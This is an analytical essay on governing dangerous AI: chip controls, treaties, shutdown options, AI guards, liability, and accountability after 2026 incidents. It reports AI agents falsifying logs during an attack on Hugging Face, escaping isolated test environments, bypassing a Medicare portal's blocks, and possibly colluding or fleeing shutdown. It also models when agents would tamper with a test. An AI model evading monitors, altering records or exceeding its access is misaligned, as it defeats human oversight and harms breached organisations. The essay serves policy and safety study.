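Suppose that η, the expected risk of getting caught, is 0.04 per hour and that ψ and c are each 0.02. The threshold is then 0.04/0.08, or 50%, so agents attack only if they think a check is more likely than not. If people made the records harder to alter and cut ψ and c to 0.005 each, the threshold would rise to 80%, and if nobody could alter the records, it would be 100%. Tripling η while ψ and c stayed at 0.02 would raise it to 75%.

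In Weingast's game, the same payoffs can lead to resistance or submission, depending on what people expect of each other. Here, agents will not start an attack below the threshold, whatever they expect of the other agents. People who can set the conditions of a test can therefore rule out an attack without knowing which agents are trustworthy.

The basic version makes strong assumptions. All agents have the same fixed belief and differ only in how much time they have left. They don't become bolder when they see nobody getting caught, and an agent that starts attacking never stops. In the actual incident, 28 of the 684 agents with a recorded start stopped attacking while they were still running.

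Graber's basic version did not match the record well. In that version, each additional attacker gives the others a reason to wait, because a trick that one agent discovers will work for all of them. Free riding is therefore a problem for AI agents too, at least in theory. But on the board, about 22% of the agents were attacking for 32 hours, and the share then rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours. This looks like a bank run, in which people rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so.

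The best-fitting versions give the agents different beliefs and have them react to six discoveries posted on the board, each of which makes attacking more useful. One of these versions reproduces five of the six features Graber was trying to explain, even though the agents in it do not influence one another. About a fifth of the agents are nearly certain of a check and attack from the start. Most of the others join as the discoveries lower the threshold, and some never do.

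The model uses the recorded times of the discoveries as inputs and does not explain why they happened when they did. About a dozen agents made the breakthroughs, around a hundred reproduced and packaged them, and about 700 used them. Like the chess crowd that followed Irina Krush in 1999, a large group relied on a few members for its ideas. Nobody has measured what the agents believed, and if a modeler can choose those beliefs afterwards, the model has a good chance of fitting the curve even if it is wrong. Graber suggests checking the beliefs against the agents' written reasoning.

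The practical advice does not depend on that fit. Telling agents that nobody will check for cheating would remove the motive to attack, but it would also make the test useless. Announcing a strict check while leaving the records within agents' reach gives them a reason to tamper with the evidence. Graber recommends keeping the records where agents cannot alter them, and also discusses decoy passwords that alert staff when used. These measures could work against an agent that its developer can still contain, but a vastly more capable agent might find a way to reach any record people could keep.

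### Public statements and employees' letters

In October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The statement brought together people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories.

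More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures. Reaching 3.5% of humanity would take about 5,600 times as many people, and signing takes much less effort than joining a mass protest. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was still training new research models, including the one that led the attack in July.

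Employees of the laboratories wrote a more limited letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. It had 1,134 signatories that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by the time Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote about it on his blog. The letter asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not demand an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) describes these as tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

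This group is small but difficult to replace. It included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. These people benefit from rapid progress, and in Cason and Mui's experiments a promise to resist was most convincing when it came from a beneficiary. But the participants in those experiments were promising to make a sacrifice, whereas signing the letter required little sacrifice, particularly from people whose own chief executive had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The public list of signatories let employees of rival companies see how many of their competitors shared their concern.

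The signatories had a reason to turn to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. If the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, as the headline says, someone would have to enforce a slowdown, but believable promises and a way to check them would be enough if they face only a coordination problem. The letter is compatible with both possibilities.

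The companies disagreed about other limits. Willison notes that a letter supporting open-weight models had appeared days earlier, and that Anthropic had not signed it. Such models helped Hugging Face defend itself, but releasing them more widely would also create more systems that no one could switch off. A broad coalition for safety can therefore split when it has to choose specific rules.

### Support for limits and willingness to act

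Many people who never sign a statement still want limits on AI. Greg Colbourn, in a comment on the online forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), quoted a poll in which only 5% of respondents supported the present course of fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until a condition for its safety had been met. These figures are second-hand, and answers to such questions can depend heavily on the wording.

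Even a reliable figure of 64% would measure opinion, not participation. Respondents can support a ban without giving up an AI service they use, paying more for products or missing a day's work. If one in twenty of those supporters joined a strike, they would make up 3.2% of the population, a little below the 3.5% at which campaigns almost never failed in Chenoweth's data. If only one in a hundred joined, they would make up 0.64%. To estimate the size of a possible movement, researchers would have to ask people what they would give up, and whether they would still do so if few others joined.

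### Pauses in training

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. The company used the time to isolate its test systems better and extend its monitoring. Profile.ru, a Russian news site, reports OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored; a competitor that skipped the monitoring would save that computing power.

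A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. According to company findings quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

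OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was far from the only incident.

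### Did pressure cause the pauses?

OpenAI attributes the August pause to its own incident and tests. In its announcement, the company said stronger safeguards had become urgent partly because of the abilities of Astra, a forthcoming model that might have crossed its critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had first paused some work earlier in August, after assessing those abilities. In September, OpenAI described the training pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident under its existing safety commitment.

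A company has reason to present a pause as its own responsible choice, so these statements don't settle the matter. The employees' letter came out three weeks before the August announcement and may have made a pause easier to approve, but it asked for government action, not a pause at any one company. The letter may also have been partly a result of the attack. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by 6abc, presented the letter as following the OpenAI incident.

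The order of events suggests that incidents and internal tests were the main cause. The 2025 statement produced no visible pause, while the September 2026 pause followed directly from another escape. OpenAI and Meta also responded differently to shared pressures. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter too, yet in August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. A headline is weak evidence of what Meta was doing. Pressure may also have affected decisions that OpenAI did not explain, such as letting outside investigators in. The case for public or employee pressure would be much stronger if a laboratory with no incident or alarming test result of its own stopped training after its staff or the public demanded it.

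## Institutions that could act for a large population

OpenAI alone decided when to pause its training in 2026 and when to resume. Most proposals for restraining a much more capable AI would give such decisions to a small public body that governments authorise before a crisis. Ordinary people would take part as voters and taxpayers, and would not all have to act at the right moment.

A small body avoids much of the free riding that weakens mass action. Compulsory taxes can fund it, and a budget of $8 billion a year would average one dollar per person worldwide. Its members know that their decisions matter, while a protester among millions has less reason to think so. They can decide within hours and keep their plans confidential, whereas a mass movement has to discuss its plans where an AI could read them. But an AI would have far fewer people to deceive, threaten or bribe.

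### Computing chips and data centres

Such a body would need something to withhold. Advanced chips may be the best candidate for a chokepoint, an input that an AI needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains how governments could control these chips. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe.

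Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could therefore record new chips as factories make them, and look for older ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors at data centres could check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Governments could refuse chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone who broke the rules.

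Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They would also ban anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

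If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on unmonitored chips makes the ban fairly hard to evade. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so someone could secretly do many of the runs that need approval.

Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the two-year run would take about four weeks, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. After a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would need approval to train it. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind most language models, delivered about two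 years' worth of these savings at once.

Limits on training are less effective against an AI that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips if each parameter took one byte. An AI that had spread to thousands of small clusters would be hard to find, though a shortage of chips would still limit how many copies it could run.

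American export controls on chips show how a determined customer gets around such limits. Chinese firms that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them through data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Withholding an input also gives the customer a reason to make a substitute. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there have been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, because Chinese companies are trying to develop their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. A vastly more capable AI might close such a gap much faster if it could get factories built.

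### Triggers agreed in advance

Even a body that controls chips may act too late if it first has to debate whether a danger is real. Governments could agree beforehand how to respond to particular events. For example, a developer might have to suspend any system that enters another organisation's computers without permission. Everyone would then know what counts as a violation, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

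The signal must be hard for the AI to hide. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Records of its behaviour are also unreliable if it can alter them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Serious harm is harder to conceal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the United States and China would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Responding after such an attack might prevent a second one, but it would be too late to help the first hospital's patients.

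Chips and electricity are physical, so an AI would have trouble hiding their use from an inspector in the building. Measuring them shows the size of a system but little about what it will do. Scher and colleagues still prefer a low limit on computation because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. They also want people to stop before training a dangerous system, since controlling one that already exists would require more intrusive monitoring of every computer that could run it.

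Any trigger also depends on someone reporting the event. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist who spoke to VOA, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Both governments would first need laws that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold. Such laws might have done little in early July 2026, when OpenAI had seen warning signs but had not yet connected them.

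It can also be hard to work out who or what caused an attack. The American research organisation RAND tested this with an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND reports that they learned uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists identifying the attacker as a key need in shaping an international response. If institutions need proof that an AI is responsible before they act, the AI could therefore have a week or more to spread.

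A trigger that requires too little proof would cause many false alarms. Suppose one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous systems and 1% of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems there would be about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so an alarm would be right only about 8% of the time. Requiring two independent signs with these rates would make an alarm right about 89% of the time, but people would miss 19% of dangerous systems instead of 10%. One sign could therefore lead to a short pause and an inspection, and two signs to a full shutdown. If the AI could hide both signs, neither rule would help.

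### A treaty and the US–China dialogue

Limits on chips work only if enough countries follow them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

One proposal is a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries could join the coalition, and those with great power or influence over AI development might also join the council. Starting with two members makes decisions faster but leaves most of the world's population with no direct say.

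Better methods could make a limit on chips ineffective, so the coalition would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

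Enforcement would begin with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt a project themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, also discusses a world in which the threat of sabotage restrains rival projects, and raises the question of how likely and stable that world would be. Either policy could start a war if a state with nuclear weapons refused to stop its project.

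The proposal is more detailed than a general call for a ban, but no government has tested it. Its designers admit that it would give up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and end the American lead. Secret projects might escape detection. A country that openly left the agreement could also resume AI development quickly, because it would still have its chips. If everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

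*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft of such a treaty in 2023, when few concrete proposals existed. The main obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues say did not exist in 2025. Twenty-four American experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for preventing AI catastrophes in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and grew more sceptical with each round of rating, according to RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

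Governments have taken small steps since then. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But before their November summit, it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

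According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

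The table compares the proposed treaty with what the two governments had announced by the start of December 2026.

| | MIRI proposal | US–China arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, and restrictions on research | Unwritten understanding about military decisions |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | None announced |
| Enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and disruption of projects | None announced |
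| Joint institution | Executive Council | Dialogue and planned incident channel |
| Other countries | Nearly all would join | No formal role |

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Frequent contact might also make later limits easier to negotiate. But a channel does not oblige either government to stop anything, and Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

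The two governments also disagree about international regulation of AI. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role. China might also hesitate to share control of chips with the United States, which refuses to sell it the best ones.

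Britain hopes to bring in more countries. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr relaying a Politico analysis, describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need the approval of the United States and China, and few people know what the pact would contain. If AI abilities keep growing at their recent pace, they would also advance a lot in the year before the summit.

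### Shutting down or isolating an AI

If prevention fails, people would need a way to stop a running AI. Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three drastic methods in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He chose methods that might reach worldwide and that the United States could attempt alone at short notice. In his scenario, the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe.

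| Option | Feasibility | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | Formidable obstacles, and unlikely to work fully | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Specialised AI to attack the rogue AI | Speculative | Could itself get out of control |

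Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective once an AI has spread worldwide. He stresses prevention and planning with others before a crisis. His preliminary study covers three options and deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. His findings are therefore of little use for judging how to respond to a system that is still in a few known buildings.

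The record is better at that early stage. The UK AI Security Institute ended every run of its test within an hour of noticing suspicious traffic. A standing shutdown system would be meant to give other operators the same ability. Staff would need legal authority to act without waiting for a minister, controls that do not pass through the AI, and regular practice. The system would not stop copies of the AI running outside the buildings the staff controlled.

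People must also be able to live without the AI for a while. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown that prevented it would do 1. Shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers came to rely on the AI and a shutdown did 100 units of harm, the chance would have to be above 10%. An AI could therefore protect itself from shutdown by becoming useful. Paper records, manual controls and spare systems would limit the harm from a shutdown, but companies save money by getting rid of them.

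A credible threat to shut an AI down could influence its behavior before anyone acted on the threat. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* treats kill switches as a form of democratic leverage. In its scenario, an AI flees its developer because it considers designing its own successor too risky. But the threat of shutdown could also push an AI to flee sooner, so developers would need to secure a system before telling it how they could switch it off.

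### AI systems as guards

Human guards may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. AI guards could watch its activity continuously and alert people or pause it. In the attack on Hugging Face, the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, which is somewhat encouraging. But that monitoring faced agents of roughly current ability that had not set out to defeat it.

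A more ambitious plan would balance several powerful AIs with different owners and goals against one another. If no AI could defeat all the others combined, each would have a reason to stop any other from becoming dominant. The AIs would then have the rough equality that Hobbes assumed among people. Humans would only need to prevent any one AI from gaining a decisive lead, which would not require them to match the strongest AI themselves.

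A balance of power between AIs would protect people only if the AIs had a reason to protect them. Two AIs might gain more by dividing the world's resources between them than by checking each other, much as pricing programs have colluded at customers' expense. They could also communicate without humans noticing. Objections from a few agents did not stop the attack on Hugging Face.

Guards may also share faults, because developers build them with similar data and methods. The trick that beat KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs. Suppose each of three guards misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the guards share, at least 5% get through, and adding more guards of the same kind does not reduce that figure.

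Developers could reduce this risk by using guards with different designs and training data, keeping them from communicating, and testing them with staged attacks. They could also limit guards to narrow powers, such as raising an alarm or pausing a system until a person decides what to do. A guard that could pursue and destroy other AIs would be more useful in a crisis but also more dangerous if it failed. Nobody has shown that a weaker guard can reliably judge a vastly more capable AI, and a guard of equal ability would itself need to be guarded.

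### Keeping the body under public control

A body strong enough to stop a dominant AI might escape public control too. It would know where the world's computing power was, decide who could use it, and keep track of leading researchers. A government could use these powers against opponents, or allow its own secret AI project while stopping everyone else's.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course is riskier. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument against letting the race continue unchecked, but it doesn't show that the proposed body would be safe or that these two dangers are the only options. Scher and colleagues recommend multilateral control, narrow powers and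 transparency.

Divided authority makes abuse harder, though it can also delay action. Suppose that five independent bodies can vote for a shutdown. Each would vote for one in a real emergency with probability 80%, and each has a 10% chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to misuse the power. The voting rule then matters a great deal:

| Votes needed | Chance of acting in a real emergency | Chance that captured bodies could act alone |
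|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five votes is a reasonable compromise in this example. If all five were required, an AI could block a shutdown by bribing or deceiving a single body. The calculation would be too optimistic if the bodies relied on the same reports, since one false report could mislead them all. The law could also let one body order a pause of a few hours and require three votes to extend it.

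The body would need to keep some details of its monitoring secret, because an AI could use them to avoid being monitored. It could still publish its legal powers, its budget and the number of systems it had stopped, while elected representatives and independent inspectors examined the confidential details. It could release the full records of each shutdown after a fixed delay. Secret rules would be harder to justify, because developers need to know the rules to follow them.

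Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would prevent emergency measures from becoming permanent by default. Scher and colleagues' agreement would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, and officials who owed their positions to the agreement might be slow to decide that the danger was over. But an AI could wait for a known expiry date or try to influence the vote on renewal. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting different dates for different powers, perhaps renewing surveillance of researchers every two years and limits on chips every ten.

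## Accountability when the agent cannot be punished

Stopping a dangerous AI does not settle who answers for what it has already done. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee has to explain herself to a medical board, which can check her account against the hospital's records and take away her licence.

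Each part could fail if the actor were a vastly more capable AI.

- Explanation. The AI could invent a plausible account and alter the records that contradict it, as agents tried to do during the attack on Hugging Face. Even an AI built to be honest may describe its own reasoning wrongly.
- Judgement. The members of the forum may not understand what the AI did, and it may be better at persuading them than anyone who gives evidence against it.
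- Consequence. Software can't go to prison, and a fine matters only to an agent that owns something, which is partly why Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose property rights for AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI might want to avoid shutdown, but a court cannot shut down copies that nobody can reach.

### What a penalty can deter

The economist Gary Becker analysed punishment as a price in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a penalty deters someone who cares only about expected gains if

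p × F > G,

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 500, detection must be more than 20% likely. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the penalty must exceed 2,000. An agent that is good at hiding therefore needs a much larger threat to deter it.

However, a company cannot pay a penalty larger than its worth. If violations are detected 5% of the time, deterring one worth 100 takes a penalty of at least 2,000. A company worth 1,000 can expect to lose at most 50, so the violation is still profitable.

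The formula also assumes that detection leads to punishment. For an AI, the chance of detection, p, has to be multiplied by q, the chance that people can still impose the penalty once they know what happened. If p is 50%, the penalty is 500 and q is 30%, the expected penalty is 75. If q were below 20%, even certain detection would not be enough to offset a gain of 100. For an AI that expected to be beyond anyone's control by the time people noticed, q would be close to zero, and no threat of later punishment would deter it.

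When a company risks an accident, it usually does so to save on precautions, such as monitoring its AI agents, and seldom because it wants the accident. Threatening to punish the company can therefore make an accident less likely, even when threatening the AI would be useless.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how accountability works when the agent is still within its developer's reach. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

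The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could make the server run commands through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

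OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked requests from the agent, which "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had also used three other Australian sites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared entirely normal.

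Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

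OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for the public to report security flaws. Staff saw it the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Five days later OpenAI apologised and said it would set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

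On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised again. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). He promised that the company would in future notify victims before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI had just reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

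Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The committee had to take much of this on trust, because the companies hold the records of what their agents do.

### Why nobody faced a charge

The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

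Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence in Australia, but a prosecutor must show intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the company or a person in it was at fault, even though the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted a prosecution anyway. He thought OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

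On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew of it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 created a similar offence for companies whose associates pay bribes.

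The government also plans a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. But under the recommendations on reporting and criminal law, officials need only consider or explore changes, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out, and parliament will not receive a bill until 2027. OpenAI has had to explain itself publicly, and its reputation has probably suffered, but no Australian authority has fined or charged it.

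Mandatory reporting may do more than a new offence, because Australia learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to disclose it. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties.

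The deterrence formula helps show how large that protection can be. Suppose a company finds a breach that outsiders have only a 5% chance of discovering, and the penalty is 2,000 whether or not the company reports it. Reporting costs the company 2,000 and silence costs it 100 on average, so it keeps quiet or avoids looking in the first place. A lower penalty for companies that report would help. But if the company saved 100 by neglecting precautions, the lower penalty must still exceed 100, or neglect would be profitable. If the penalty for reporting companies were 120, the penalty for concealment would have to be above 2,400 for silence to cost more on average than reporting.

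### Liability for developers and deployers

Courts can also make companies pay their victims. In most accident cases, the victim must show negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to show for an AI when experts disagree about which precautions would have been enough. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require.

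The company that deploys a system may share the blame. A bank that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts has made a choice the developer could not control. If the developer always paid for the loss, the bank would have less reason to be careful. Courts would therefore need some way to divide the loss between them.

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. A catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would bankrupt even a company worth $1 trillion, and its owners would lose no more than their shares. A worse catastrophe might leave no court to hear the claim.

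Weil proposes charging developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe that did not happen. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion. If developers can expect the same system to cause ten smaller accidents that reach the courts, the courts should add $100 million in punitive damages for each one. The developer then faces the full expected cost while it can still pay.

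This would require a change in American law, since courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts would also have to estimate very small probabilities, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. In the Medicare case, compensation would cover little more than the cost of the investigation. To add punitive damages, a judge would have to decide whether an intrusion that Kwon called "not super sophisticated" revealed any risk of a catastrophe.

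The method also works only if smaller accidents happen first. If the system in the example had only a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident, the extra damages for that accident would have to be $10 billion. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would cause no such accidents, so its developer would never pay these damages. Weil's proposal is therefore more useful against careless companies whose systems fail often and visibly than against a dominant agent that waits to act.

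Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before the first accident, and an insurer could refuse to cover a company that took poor precautions. But insurers cannot pay the full cost of a catastrophe either. An insurer that could pay at most $50 billion would expect to lose $5 million on the system in the example (one ten-thousandth of $50 billion), so it might charge only a little more than that for a risk whose expected cost to society is $1 billion. The government could set the premium and keep the money, but this would be a tax on risk.

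Audits and incident reports raise the chance of detection, so they make any penalty more effective. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may examine and who pays for it. The investigators of the July attack, for example, had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies.

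### Duties built into the AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will break the law for their owners. A human employee may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but an AI has no such fear. A law-following agent would refuse because its developers had trained it to. The proposal treats AI systems as having legal duties without giving them rights or legal personality.

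Such a duty applies before any harm occurs, so it does not rely on detection or punishment. It could have prevented the Medicare breach, since an agent that respected the law on unauthorised access would have stopped when the portal refused its requests. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the duty especially important for agents that do government work. Agents bound by the duty would also refuse to help with an illegal coup, though they would offer less protection against a ruler who could change the law first.

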